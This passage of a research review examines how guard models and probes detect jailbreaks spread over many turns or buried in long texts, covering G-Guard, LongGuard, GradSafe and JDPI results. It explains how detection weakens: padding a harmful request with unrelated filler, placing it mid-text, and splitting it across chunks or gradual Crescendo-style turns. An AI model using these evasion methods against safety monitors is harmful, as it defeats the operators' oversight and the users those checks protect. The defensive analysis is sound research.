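### One attack over five to ten turns

For the first condition, Huang and colleagues used JailbreakBench and spread a single attack over more queries, lengthening the conversation from 5 to 10 user turns. They report that recall fell slightly while accuracy and precision stayed high, but they show the values only as curves in a figure.

The slight fall is in the direction the calculations predict. It is also smaller than the fall in the worked example, where a guard that adds up separate turn scores detected 30% of attacks spread over five turns and 20% of those spread over ten. The two results are not directly comparable, because the example assumed a false-positive rate of 5% and a fixed total signal, whereas each of ActorAttack's extra queries may give the guard new evidence.

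Stable accuracy here is weak evidence that the detector still catches as many attacks. The recall curve measures that directly. On a balanced set with precision constant at 0.75, accuracy equals 0.5 plus a third of recall. If recall fell by 15 percentage points, accuracy would fall by only 5, because the detector would also raise fewer false alarms.

Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to longer conversations being more complex and to the attacker's intent being fragmented. This is plausible, but retrieval could produce the same pattern. The conversation's vector is an average of its queries, so as queries are added, it may move away from the labelled question that matches the attack. To tell these explanations apart, they would have to vary the number of turns with retrieval switched off, or give G-Guard the correct labelled question at every length.

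The extra turns in this test are part of the attack, not unrelated padding, so the slight fall in recall is weak evidence about dilution. Ten queries is also short for a real conversation with an assistant.

### Several attacks and more than 500 queries

The second condition places several distinct attacks, each with many turns, in the same conversation. For these far longer conversations, Huang and colleagues instead plotted inference speed against the number of queries, with and without the selection step that limits the graph. G-Guard slows down sharply as the graph grows without selection, but its speed remains stable beyond 500 queries when selection is used.

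The experiment gives no detection curve for several attacks. Its only statement about detection is that selection causes little drop in accuracy, without a number. This appears to compare G-Guard with and without selection, rather than conversations containing many attacks with those containing one. The statement would be true even if accuracy were equally poor in both versions.

Huang and colleagues also don't report how many attacks the conversations contain or how many harmless queries separate them. If each attack took five queries and no harmless queries separated the attacks, a 500-query conversation would contain 100 attacks. A guard that raised only one alarm in that conversation would have perfect conversation recall but a per-attack recall of 1%.

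G-Guard's design gives some reason to expect problems in this condition. It retrieves one labelled question for the whole conversation, based on one average. This works well when all the fragments point to the same goal, but with two goals the average can fall between them. Suppose that (0, 1) in the earlier illustration stands for questions about the present instead of questions about cooking. Equal weights again give an average of (0.5, 0.5), which has a similarity of 0.71 to the labelled question for either goal. If the list also contains a harmless question about party planning with the vector (0.8, 0.6), its similarity to the average is 0.99, and G-Guard retrieves it instead of either harmful question.

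The attention layer might prevent this by shifting nearly all the weight to the user's current goal. Selection would then also help by removing entities from the earlier attack. Consecutive attacks would be easier to separate this way than interleaved ones, which would require the weights to shift back and forth at almost every query. The merged graph could also cause false alarms after an attack has ended, if a harmless query mentions an entity that the attack used. The speed measurements don't test any of these possibilities.

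The two conditions can't be compared because one experiment measures detection over 5 to 10 turns, while the other measures speed over more than 500 queries. The second experiment does show that this kind of detector need not slow down as a conversation grows, which is useful to an operator.

### Doubts about the design

The largest doubt concerns retrieval, which accounts for most of G-Guard's advantage on JailbreakBench. The attack questions in the retrieval list come from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and GPT-4o, the same sources as the questions that Huang and colleagues expanded into test conversations. They don't describe any step that keeps the two sets apart. If the list includes the original question behind a test conversation, along with its label, G-Guard only has to find that question to classify the conversation.

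The large drop in false positives is consistent with this concern. If the harmless entries in the list also come from the test sources, G-Guard can look up the harmless conversations too, and the label "It is benign" would keep them from being flagged. But the same drop could occur if retrieval generalises from similar questions. Huang and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by removing each test conversation's original question from the list, or by leaving out whole topics. Until someone does this, the figures with retrieval are best read as results for attacks whose goals may already be on G-Guard's list. On unfamiliar goals, performance could fall towards that of the version without retrieval, or even below it if wrong labels in the graph cause the network to misclassify conversations.

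The number of original questions is also small. If HarmBench contributed only attacks, all 100 harmless questions came from JailbreakBench, and about 100 harmful ones probably did too, since the test set is balanced. The 27% false-positive rate would then be based on variations of about 100 harmless questions, however many conversations Huang and colleagues generated from them.

The results are also limited because the study used only one attack generator, ActorAttack. It moves from one question to the next in a recognisable way, so G-Guard could perform quite differently against other automated methods or against people who improvise. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that G-Guard's effectiveness against unseen types of attack is uncertain because it relies on learned patterns and retrieval.

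They also warn that selection may discard important evidence in extremely long conversations, especially if the attacker has spread the harmful intent over many turns. This qualifies their claim that selection preserves the essential context. The risk is greatest when a single attack is spread thinly over hundreds of queries, which neither experiment tests. The test of spread attacks stopped at ten turns, where the graph may have been too small to trigger selection. The test with more than 500 queries used several attacks, and the paper gives only one sentence of evidence on detection in that test.

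The computer science bibliography dblp lists the work of Huang and colleagues as a 2025 preprint, with no conference version. Independent replications are hard to find, and later work doesn't always compare against G-Guard. *SafeDream*, an April 2026 paper on the same kind of attack, compares its detector with five guard models and three methods that change the assistant's training, but not with G-Guard.

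## Controlled tests with one harmful passage in a long text

An attacker can also leave an attack in one piece and surround it with harmless text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested guard models on texts of 256 to 32,768 words, each containing one labelled passage. In the longest texts, most of the guards missed the large majority of harmful passages.

### The design

Chen and colleagues took the passages from 17 public benchmarks for guard models. The passages are user prompts and assistant answers, each labeled safe or unsafe. The surrounding text comes from English Wikipedia. To keep harmful material out of it, they ran several guards over every piece and discarded any that at least one flagged.

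The tests used texts of eight lengths, with the passage at the start, at the end, or at one of three points in between. The filler was either random or as close as possible to the passage's topic. This gave 3,800 texts at each length, 2,200 of them with an unsafe passage.

In this design, the harmful share of the text shrinks as the text gets longer. A 100-word passage makes up 39% of a 256-word text but only 0.3% of a 32,768-word text. If recall falls, either change could be the cause. Chen and colleagues therefore built a control in which they repeated an unsafe passage until it filled the whole text, so the text was entirely harmful at every length.

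### Recall at each length

The test covered 13 guard models in 15 configurations, because two of the models have both a strict and a loose mode. Average recall on unsafe texts across the configurations fell by 50 percentage points as text length increased from 256 to 32,768 words. The table shows results for six configurations, in percent. Safe recall is the share of harmless texts that the guard passes.

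| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | Safe recall, shortest to longest | Unparseable outputs at 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 83.8 to 56.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 92.1 to 98.3 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Guard V2 8B | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 | 92.1 to 85.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 | 84.8 to 95.3 | 0.0 |
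| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 | 67.2 to 77.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 | 81.1 to 79.9 | 6.5 |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard lost only 15 points. It writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which might help, but two other guards that do the same lost 44 and 63 points. The decline is steady on average, but Nemotron Guard V2 partly recovered after 4,096 words.

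Some guards also stopped producing readable verdicts. Chen and colleagues counted any output they couldn't parse as wrong, so it became a miss on an unsafe text and a false alarm on a harmless one. WildGuard produced such outputs for 1,509 of the 3,800 longest texts. Bad formatting can't explain its collapse in recall. Even if all 1,509 texts had been unsafe, WildGuard would have flagged only 2 of the remaining 691 unsafe texts. Formatting accounts for much of its fall in safe recall. An operator who blocked every unparseable output would avoid some misses but also block many harmless texts.

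Safe recall changed by only about one point on average because it fell in the four configurations with many unparseable outputs and rose by an average of 7.9 points in the other 11. As texts got longer, these 11 became more likely to output "safe" whatever the passage contained.

A lower threshold for long texts could therefore recover part of the lost recall. Suppose that Llama Guard 3's scores for harmful and harmless texts follow two normal curves of equal width. Its recall and false-positive rate then imply that the centres of the curves are 1.83 standard deviations apart at 256 words and 1.05 apart at 32,768. If an operator lowered the threshold on the longest texts until the false-positive rate returned to 7.9%, its level at 256 words, recall would be about 36% instead of 14.5%. That would recover roughly two fifths of the lost recall. The rest is lost because the scores separate harmful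 from harmless texts less well at that length.

The passage's position mattered more as the text grew. In user prompts, guards caught passages at either end more often than passages in between. The gap was 7 points at 256 words and 31 points at 16,384. At 32,768 words, the advantage of the end position shrank sharply. This suggests that in a conversation, a guard is more likely to miss a harmful request in the middle than one in the latest message.

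Filler on the same topic as the harmful passage hid it less well than random filler, by about 2 to 4 points. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because related text keeps the guard's internal signals of risk active. An attacker may therefore gain a little more by padding a conversation with unrelated text, such as cooking questions, than by staying near the subject.

### Dilution or length?

With Wikipedia filler, average recall over the 13 models (counting only the strict modes) fell from 76.0% to 25.1%, a loss of about 51 points. With the passage repeated, it fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, a loss of about 18 points. If length alone caused the 18-point loss, dilution accounts for the other 33 points lost with Wikipedia filler.

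This split is approximate. A 100-word passage appears more than 300 times in the longest control texts, and the repetition may partly offset the effect of length on detection. But a guard might also fail on hundreds of identical copies for reasons that wouldn't affect an ordinary long text. The control also has no harmless passages, so a guard that flagged anything repetitive would score well.

Length may also reduce recall much more in some guards than in others. Chen and colleagues report no drop in recall under repetition for the six guards whose internals they studied. If that is right, the other seven lost about 33 points on average.

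Other researchers disagree about whether length alone harms language models. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance dropped by at least 7.9% with 30,000 tokens of hidden filler, which the models could not attend to but which still took up positions in the text. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, objects that hiding tokens this way leaves a long gap between positions, which models never encounter in training. Liu asked small models to find a four-digit code in a long text. With 32,000 tokens of visible, neutral filler, one model was right 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu hid the same filler, accuracy dropped to about half.

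Liu's results make the guards' failure more puzzling, because neutral filler barely reduced that model's performance. A likely explanation is that the tasks differ. Liu's question named the exact item to look up, so the model could match it to the right sentence, whereas a guard has to look for any policy violation with no particular word to match. Liu's models failed when the filler contained other codes for the same item, and a Wikipedia article contains no such competing answers. So a model that is good at finding facts in long documents may not be good at moderating them.

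Some detectors fail on long texts simply because they never read all of them. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examined a detector with a limit of 256 tokens on a task where it had to check an answer against a source passage. The source came first, so the limit cut off the question and the answer in every input longer than 1,000 tokens. Removing the limit did not solve the problem on this task. A version that compares numerical summaries of texts could read the whole input, but its AUC stayed at about 0.46 to 0.56, close to chance, because such summaries are too coarse to show whether an answer agrees with its source.

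### From attention to verdict

To explain dilution, Chen and colleagues looked at attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it computes its next output. Each token $j$ gets a score $s_j$, and the model turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Every additional token adds to the sum in the denominator, so even irrelevant text reduces the attention on the rest. Suppose a harmful passage has 100 tokens, each with 50 times the weight $e^{s}$ of a filler token. In a text of 256 tokens, the passage gets 97% of the attention. In a text of 32,768 tokens, it gets 13%, although each of its tokens still has 50 times the weight of a filler token.

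Attention measurements fit this account. Chen and colleagues recorded attention in all six guards at the point where the model produces its verdict. Between the shortest and longest texts, attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 and shifted to the filler. In the repetition control, attention on harmful text rose slightly.

They next examined the verdict itself. A guard gives "unsafe" and "safe" a raw score each, called a logit, and outputs the one with the higher score. The margin between them is

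$$\text{margin} = \ell(\text{unsafe}) - \ell(\text{safe})$$

Adding Wikipedia filler to unsafe texts shrank the average margin in all six guards. If the margin for a text drops below zero, the guard's verdict changes to "safe". Repetition did not consistently shrink the margin.

Attention, margin and recall could all fall with length without one causing the next. Chen and colleagues therefore checked whether they were still correlated after removing the effect of length. Across 48 combinations of guard and length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and recall. These combinations cover only six models, so differences between the models could produce part of this pattern. Chen and colleagues do not claim that it proves causation.

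Chen and colleagues' interventions are better evidence. In texts of 8,192 words or more, the six guards caught 47.8% of the unsafe passages. When everything except the passage and the guard's instructions was hidden, recall rose to 70.2%. When an equal amount of random filler was left visible instead of the passage, the guards still flagged 24.0%. Shortening the visible text therefore helps only if the passage stays visible. Because the guards could not see the passage in the filler test, the 24.0% also suggests that something else triggered some of the original 47.8%.

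The other intervention changed attention directly. A model computes attention in many parallel units, called heads, and a small share of them do most of the detection of harmful text. The top 5% accounted for between 28% and 52% of all attention on the passage. Chen and colleagues selected heads that consistently gave passage tokens more attention than filler tokens, then multiplied their attention to the passage. Doubling it raised recall by 1.5 points, and multiplying it by eight raised recall by 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads had no benefit.

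So these heads affect the verdict, but even the largest boost recovered less than a third of the 22 points gained by hiding the filler. The loss of attention in a few heads partly explains dilution, but other parts of the model must also contribute.

### Scoring in chunks and sharpening attention

An operator can't use either intervention in practice without knowing where the harmful passage is. Chen and colleagues developed two remedies that don't need this information or any further training.

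Chunked detection cuts the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard on each piece and flags the text if any piece is unsafe. This applies the maximum rule to chunks instead of turns. A 100-word passage inside a 256-word chunk makes up 39% of the guard's input for that chunk, however long the full text is.

Head sharpening keeps the whole text and divides the selected heads' attention scores by a number $\tau$ below 1 before the model turns the scores into shares. This widens the gap between high and low scores. With $\tau = 0.5$, the 50-fold advantage in the earlier illustration becomes 2,500-fold, and the passage's share of attention in the long text rises from 13% to 88%. Real filler is less uniform than in the illustration, and sharpening also amplifies any harmless token that these heads score highly.

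*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) studies a related adjustment and calls it ad hoc, because attention still disperses once the input is long enough. In the illustration, about 250,000 filler tokens would bring the passage's share back down to a half.

Chen and colleagues chose the settings for each guard by text length and by whether it was judging a prompt or an answer. They first ran the guard normally and applied the remedy only if the guard output "safe". The table gives averages for the six guards on test texts not used to choose the settings. It also shows how much text the guards processed relative to one normal run.

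| Method | F1 on unsafe texts | False-positive rate | Cost at 256 words | Cost at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 64.9 | 16.9% | 1 | 1 |
| With chunked detection | 82.0 | 29.4% | 1.44 | 2.94 |
| With head sharpening | 76.4 | 21.9% | 1.48 | 1.76 |

Chunking helped more than sharpening, especially on long texts. At 32,768 words, it roughly doubled the F1 score, from 40 to 79. Sharpening needs less compute and raises fewer false alarms, but the operator needs access to the model's internals. For a guard that already performed well on long texts, such as PolyGuard, neither remedy made much difference on average across Chen and colleagues' five test sets.

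The F1 scores make chunking look better than it would in live use, because 58% of the test texts are unsafe. When attacks are rare, the rise in the false-positive rate from 17% to 29% matters far more. But many of the harmless passages come from benchmarks whose examples are designed to look risky, so both rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic.

False alarms increase with the number of chunks, as expected when a text's score is the maximum of its chunk scores. With fixed 64-word chunks, the guards flagged 22% of harmless texts at 256 words and 75% at 32,768 words, where each text has 512 chunks. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.27% per chunk would be enough to reach 75%. With 512-word chunks, the guards flagged 35% of the longest harmless texts. The harmless texts came from Wikipedia, and Chen and colleagues had already removed whatever their filtering guards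 flagged.

### The same problem in other detectors

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found dilution in a different kind of detector. They studied probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read an assistant's internal activations. The researchers placed harmful requests in very long prompts filled with code. Their long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

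The table compares five probes that differ in how they combine token scores or in their training data. Only the third probe's training data included long prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 |
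| Attention-weighted mean, trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 |
| Highest weighted mean over any ten tokens in a row | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 |
| Maximum over single tokens | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 2.7 |

The plain mean missed almost every attack in a long prompt, since a short request hardly changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Taking the maximum over single tokens eliminated the misses but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The probe that averaged over ten tokens before taking the maximum avoided most of both errors, because one odd token could no longer trigger an alarm. Chunked detection might benefit from a similar step, such as requiring two neighbouring chunks to look suspicious, though very short attacks would then be easier to miss.

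Training on long prompts worked about as well as training on short ones but cost 22 times as much. Results for a guard model from the software company ServiceNow also suggest that training can help. *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. In a test with malicious content inserted into documents and conversations of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the guard caught 96% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it caught only 78% of the unsafe ones. The test had just 282 items and was built by the model's developers, so it is weaker evidence than Chen and colleagues' comparison of many guards, but it does suggest that the collapse at 32,768 words isn't inevitable.

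### If the attack is in pieces

Chen and colleagues used mostly encyclopedia text as filler, but they also tried real conversations between users and a chatbot. With conversations as filler, average recall for the six guards fell from 68.7% at 256 words to 27.3% at 32,768, based on roughly 50 unsafe passages at each length. Harmless dialogue can therefore dilute an attack too, and Sheta and colleagues suspect that dilution also explains the results of their replayed attacks. But the harmful passage stayed intact in all of Chen and colleagues' texts and had no connection to the conversation around it, so the experiment represents an attacker who pads one blunt request with small talk much better than one who divides the request into harmless-looking questions.

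Chunking could work badly against divided attacks. In the surprise-party example, suppose that each question about halls lands in a different chunk, surrounded by recipes. The guard then reads one innocent question at a time and passes every chunk. Smaller chunks make this more likely. If two short fragments are $d$ words apart and the chunk boundaries fall at random, the chance that both land in the same chunk of $W$ words is

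$$1 - \frac{d}{W} \quad \text{for } d < W$$

and zero if they are further apart. Fragments 100 words apart share a 512-word chunk 80% of the time, but a 128-word chunk only 22% of the time. Overlapping chunks help with nearby fragments. Kasundra and colleagues used them to run a detector that can read only 512 tokens at once. If each chunk shares half its words with the next, any two fragments within half a chunk of each other will appear together somewhere. Fragments separated by a long stretch of small talk still won't.

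In Chen and colleagues' procedure, the guard reads the whole text before any chunking, and an "unsafe" verdict at that stage stands. Chunking therefore can't lose an attack that the guard catches in the full text. This safeguard is only partial, because dilution makes the full reading less reliable in a long conversation, and no other reading is guaranteed to contain all the fragments of an attack spread over many turns.

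Head sharpening keeps the fragments together, but it can only amplify differences in attention that already exist. If the heads give a question about halls no more attention than a question about soup, the halls question has an advantage of 1, and sharpening leaves it at 1. Sharpening therefore helps only if the fragments look at least somewhat suspicious in context.

The last column of Kramár and colleagues' results also suggests that overcoming dilution isn't enough to catch multi-turn attacks. The ten-token probe missed 3.0% of attacks in long prompts but 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included multi-turn attacks and no long prompts. The maximum over single tokens missed only 2.7% of multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. These attacks become openly malicious after several turns, so attacks that never do may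 be even harder to detect.

Designers of document search face a similar choice of chunk size. *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* (2026) describes how one relevant sentence has little effect on a large chunk's score, while small chunks can split an answer into parts that each score poorly. It proposes searching small chunks and then retrieving the larger section around any match. A guard could similarly score short pieces and reread the wider conversation when one looks mildly suspicious. That would reduce dilution without judging every fragment alone, but at least one fragment would still have to score high enough to trigger the second reading.

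## Replayed attacks: how much of the conversation should a guard read?

Chen and colleagues kept each harmful passage in one piece, so their tests can't show how much history a guard needs when the attacker splits a request across turns. Other researchers study this by replaying recorded attacks and recorded harmless conversations. They run the same guard over each conversation several times and change only how much of it the guard reads, so any change in detection comes from that difference.

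In a replay, however, the attacker can't react to the guard. When the adapted Llama Guard in *TRACE* flags an answer, the system replaces it with a refusal. A live attacker who sees the refusal may reword the request or give up, but in a replay the recorded messages stay the same. Replay therefore measures how well a guard recognises attacks aimed at a different target, and it probably overstates how well the guard protects against attackers who can probe it.

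### A detector that reads gradients

Sheta and colleagues replayed attacks through GradSafe, an existing detector for single prompts. GradSafe measures how the assistant's own model would have to change to comply with the user.

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A gradient lists, for each parameter, how a small change would affect the chance of a particular output. GradSafe adds the word "Sure" after the user's text, as if the assistant were agreeing to help, and computes the gradient for that reply. Different harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point the same way within a small set of parameters $\theta_S$. GradSafe averages the gradients of some known harmful prompts into a reference direction $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ and scores a new text $x$ by its cosine similarity to that direction:

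$$S(x) = \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta_S} L(x, \text{"Sure"}),\; g_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

Here $L$ measures how unlikely the reply is under the model. The assistant doesn't have to generate any text for this check, so the operator can run it before the assistant answers. However, the operator needs access to the model's parameters.

Sheta and colleagues ran GradSafe on windows of one, two, three, four, five and seven user turns. They joined the turns in each window into one text and took the highest window score. In a separate full-history setting, they joined all the user turns and scored the combined text once.

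The seven-turn window is more similar to the one-turn window than it sounds. It contains only one turn at the start of the conversation and two at the second turn, so the guard still reads a blunt opening request on its own. In the full-history setting, the guard never reads such short excerpts.

### Short windows did best on human-written attacks

The main test used 537 human-written jailbreak conversations from MHJ, a public collection. For comparison, Sheta and colleagues drew 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with a chatbot, and matched their lengths to those of the attacks. Without this matching, a detector that takes the highest of many scores could appear to work just because one group had more turns.

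The table includes two further tests, on gradual attacks and on a second model. Recall is given at a 10% false-positive rate.

| User turns read at once | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1: AUC | Recall | Gradual attacks, Llama 3.1: AUC | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5: AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 50.8% | 0.502 | 0.561 | 14.5% |
| 2 | 0.787 | 42.3% | 0.365 | 0.564 | 14.3% |
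| 3 | 0.761 | 40.0% | 0.305 | 0.573 | 12.9% |
| 7 | 0.736 | not given | 0.301 | 0.555 | 10.1% |
| Full history | 0.738 | 32.0% | 0.316 | 0.591 | 9.7% |

On Llama 3.1, each additional turn in the window worsened detection of the human-written attacks. AUC was 0.049 lower with three turns than with one (95% confidence interval 0.033 to 0.064).

Short windows had a larger advantage over the full history in long conversations. For conversations with seven or more user turns, the AUC was 0.86 with windows of one or two turns, 0.84 with three and 0.74 with the full history. The one-turn window also did better in each of the six groups of attack tactics that had enough examples to compare.

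A one-turn window can catch an attack only if some turn looks suspicious on its own. At a 10% false-positive rate, it caught about half of the attacks, so about half contain a turn that scores higher than every turn in 90% of the harmless conversations. Evidently, people who write jailbreaks by hand often make a fairly open request at some point. Such attacks are closer to the concentrated attacks in the worked example, for which taking the maximum score works well, than to the fragmented attacks that Mishra and colleagues describe.

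Even the best setting raises far too many false alarms for automatic blocking. With one attack per thousand conversations, the one-turn detector would raise about 200 false alarms for every attack it caught.

### Is it dilution?

Sheta and colleagues attribute the loss to dilution, meaning that harmless turns pull the gradient away from the reference direction. In a simplified example with two parameters, suppose the reference direction is (1, 0) and a harmful turn alone produces exactly that gradient, for a score of 1. If each harmless turn adds (0, 0.5), three of them turn the gradient into (1, 1.5), and the score drops to 0.55 because the harmful part, though unchanged, makes up less of the total.

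Sheta and colleagues tried three ways of subtracting the harmless part with the three-turn window, and all of them lowered the AUC, from 0.761 to between 0.667 and 0.717. If dilution were the only cause, subtraction should have restored the score. In a smaller trial with 120 attacks and 120 harmless conversations, they removed the directions in which harmless gradients usually vary, and the AUC fell from 0.779 to 0.704. The harmless turns apparently share directions with the attack, so removing those directions also removes part of the attack signal. Dilution remains a reasonable explanation for Llama 3.1, especially since the gap grows with length, but the harmless turns must do more than add unrelated noise.

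### Gradual attacks and a second model

The detector failed on attacks from Crescendo, an automated method that starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards a harmful goal. Sheta and colleagues ran Crescendo on 200 goals and kept the 149 attacks that succeeded against Llama 3.1. With a one-turn window, the detector's AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. With a three-turn window it was 0.31, meaning the detector scored a harmless conversation higher than an attack in about seven of ten comparisons.

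Sheta and colleagues were right to leave out the other 51 runs, which had crashed and left only the original harmful goal as a single prompt. Including them would have raised the one-turn AUC to 0.59, even though they don't test gradual attacks.

Part of the below-chance result may come from a mismatch in length. The successful Crescendo attacks average about three user turns, but the harmless conversations still had the lengths of the human-written attacks, and 580 of the 2,000 were in the longest group. If the scores of attack turns and harmless turns were drawn independently from the same distribution, a three-turn attack would have a higher maximum than a seven-turn harmless conversation only 3 times in 10. The effect would be smaller over the whole sample, because many of the harmless conversations are short too. Taking the maximum over more turns also can't explain the full-history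 AUC of 0.32, since that setting gives each conversation only one score.

The wording of the attacks is probably the larger cause. Sheta and colleagues read the successful conversations and found that the attack questions were neutral and formal and rarely stated the harmful request, while real users often write about sensitive or emotional subjects. The harmful material appeared mainly in the assistant's answers, which the detector never received. Reversing the detector's scores wouldn't fix it, because it would then miss the human-written attacks.

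Sheta and colleagues also repeated the main test on Qwen2.5, another assistant model, with a new reference direction. Every setting was close to chance. Full history had the highest AUC, at 0.59 against 0.56 for one turn, which they describe as a reversal of the order on Llama 3.1. But at a 10% false-positive rate, recall still fell with every added turn, from 14.5% with one turn to 9.7% with the full history, about what random flagging would achieve. Full history helped only at thresholds that flag a larger share of harmless conversations. These results are good evidence that the detector doesn't carry over to Qwen2.5, but they only weakly suggest that Qwen2.5 needs more context.

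### The harmless conversations change the result

The detector's measured performance depends even more on the harmless conversations than on the window size. In an earlier version of the test, Sheta and colleagues used 183 harmless conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated on subjects such as cooking and travel. With the same attacks and a three-turn window, the AUC was 0.98 against these conversations and 0.76 against WildChat.

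They then applied the threshold with the best F1 score on the synthetic data to real conversations from WildChat. The share of conversations flagged rose from 8.7% on the synthetic data to 90.9% on WildChat, and with full history it rose from 15.3% to 90.7%.

The synthetic conversations are also shorter, mostly two turns long, so the maximum produces fewer false alarms on them, but this explains only a small part of the jump. If a two-turn conversation has an 8.7% chance of an alarm and windows are independent, a seven-turn conversation has a 27% chance, and reaching 91% would take about 52 turns. The jump is also nearly the same in the full-history setting, where each conversation gets only one score.

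The choice of threshold also contributed. Attacks made up about three quarters of the synthetic test set, and F1 doesn't count harmless conversations that the detector correctly passes, so the threshold with the best F1 on such a set will allow many false alarms. An operator who had fixed the false-positive rate at 1% would have started from a higher threshold.

Sheta and colleagues found jailbreak templates and adversarial role-play among the supposedly harmless WildChat conversations and left them in, because real traffic contains such material. These mislabelled attacks lower the AUC, but they can't explain most of the difference. If a share $c$ of the "harmless" set were attacks like the others, an AUC of 0.98 would become $0.98(1-c) + 0.5c$. Nearly half of that set would have to be attacks to bring the AUC down to 0.76.

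Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found a similar problem with single prompts. They set GradSafe's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied it to real user prompts from ToxicChat. It flagged between 8% and 30% of them, depending on the assistant model. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the false alarm rate back down but also reduced recall. With Mistral, average detection over twelve kinds of attack dropped from 75% to 35%.

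Even between two sets of real traffic, the same threshold can flag different shares of messages. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of opening messages in WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of those in another chat collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Mishra and colleagues set thresholds on a benchmark they constructed and tried them on about 1,000 real conversations with 2 to 16 user turns. One of their detectors flagged 11.6% or 20% of these conversations, depending on the version of the benchmark, and two others flagged none. A threshold too high to flag any ordinary conversations may also miss attacks in the same traffic.

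An operator needs harmless conversations of realistic length from the service itself to set a threshold. The same data is needed to choose a window, because testing windows on polished synthetic chats can't show how much noise real history adds.

### A detector that improved with history

A different kind of detector did much better when it could read earlier turns. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, trained a small language model to turn texts into vectors, so that harmful texts lie close together and far from harmless ones. They grouped the vectors of each class into clusters and used the cluster centres as prototypes, or typical examples. The detector, called JDPI, measures the distance $d_h$ from a new text to the nearest harmful prototype and the distance $d_b$ to the nearest harmless one, and converts them into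 a score:

$$p = \frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T} + e^{-d_b/T}}$$

$T$ controls how sharply the score changes with the difference between the two distances. With $d_h = 0.2$, $d_b = 0.6$ and $T = 0.5$, the score is 0.69. A text equally far from both classes scores 0.5.

Qiu and Li replayed 896 test conversations in two ways, with JDPI reading either the current user turn alone or all the user turns so far. An alarm at any turn flagged the whole conversation. The harmless conversations include 168 ordinary ones and 160 that use alarming words for a harmless goal, such as preventing domestic abuse. All results are percentages.

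| Input | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Ordinary harmless conversations flagged | Harmless ones with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current turn | 77.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 28.6 | 75.0 |
| All user turns so far | 89.3 | 95.8 | 22.0 | 0.0 | 45.0 |

Reading the conversation history reduced both missed attacks and false alarms, but mainly false alarms. Of the 108 additional conversations that JDPI judged correctly, 96 were harmless and 12 were attacks. A word that looks dangerous in one message can prove harmless once the detector reads the messages before it. Sheta and colleagues' detector did not benefit comparably from context.

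A detector that flags everything would have an accuracy of 63.4%, because that is the share of test conversations that are attacks. JDPI did flag everything at an early stage of its training, with or without history. Its threshold was then 0.25, low enough to flag even a text equally far from both classes, compared with 0.60 in the final version. Qiu and Li tested five later stages of training, and history raised accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points at every one, so the advantage doesn't depend on choosing a favorable version. At two of those stages, however, history also raised the share of attacks that JDPI missed, from 2.8% to 4.9% at one and from 1.4% to 4.2% at the other.

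The test conversations come from a dataset that Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues published in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024). The attacks hide a request behind a word-substitution code and spread the parts over several messages. Each part means very little without the others, and there is no small talk between the parts. Adding earlier turns therefore gives JDPI more of the attack and hardly any padding.

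The harmless conversations follow the same coded pattern, so the comparison is fair within the dataset but doesn't represent ordinary traffic. Qiu and Li also trained JDPI on other conversations from the same dataset. They kept all versions of a goal in the same split, so the detector couldn't look up a test goal, as G-Guard possibly could, but it had been trained on the format. JDPI trained on this dataset was only 67% accurate on single prompts from WildGuardMix, another benchmark. Qiu and Li didn't replay real conversations, so we don't know how often JDPI with full history would flag conversations from WildChat.

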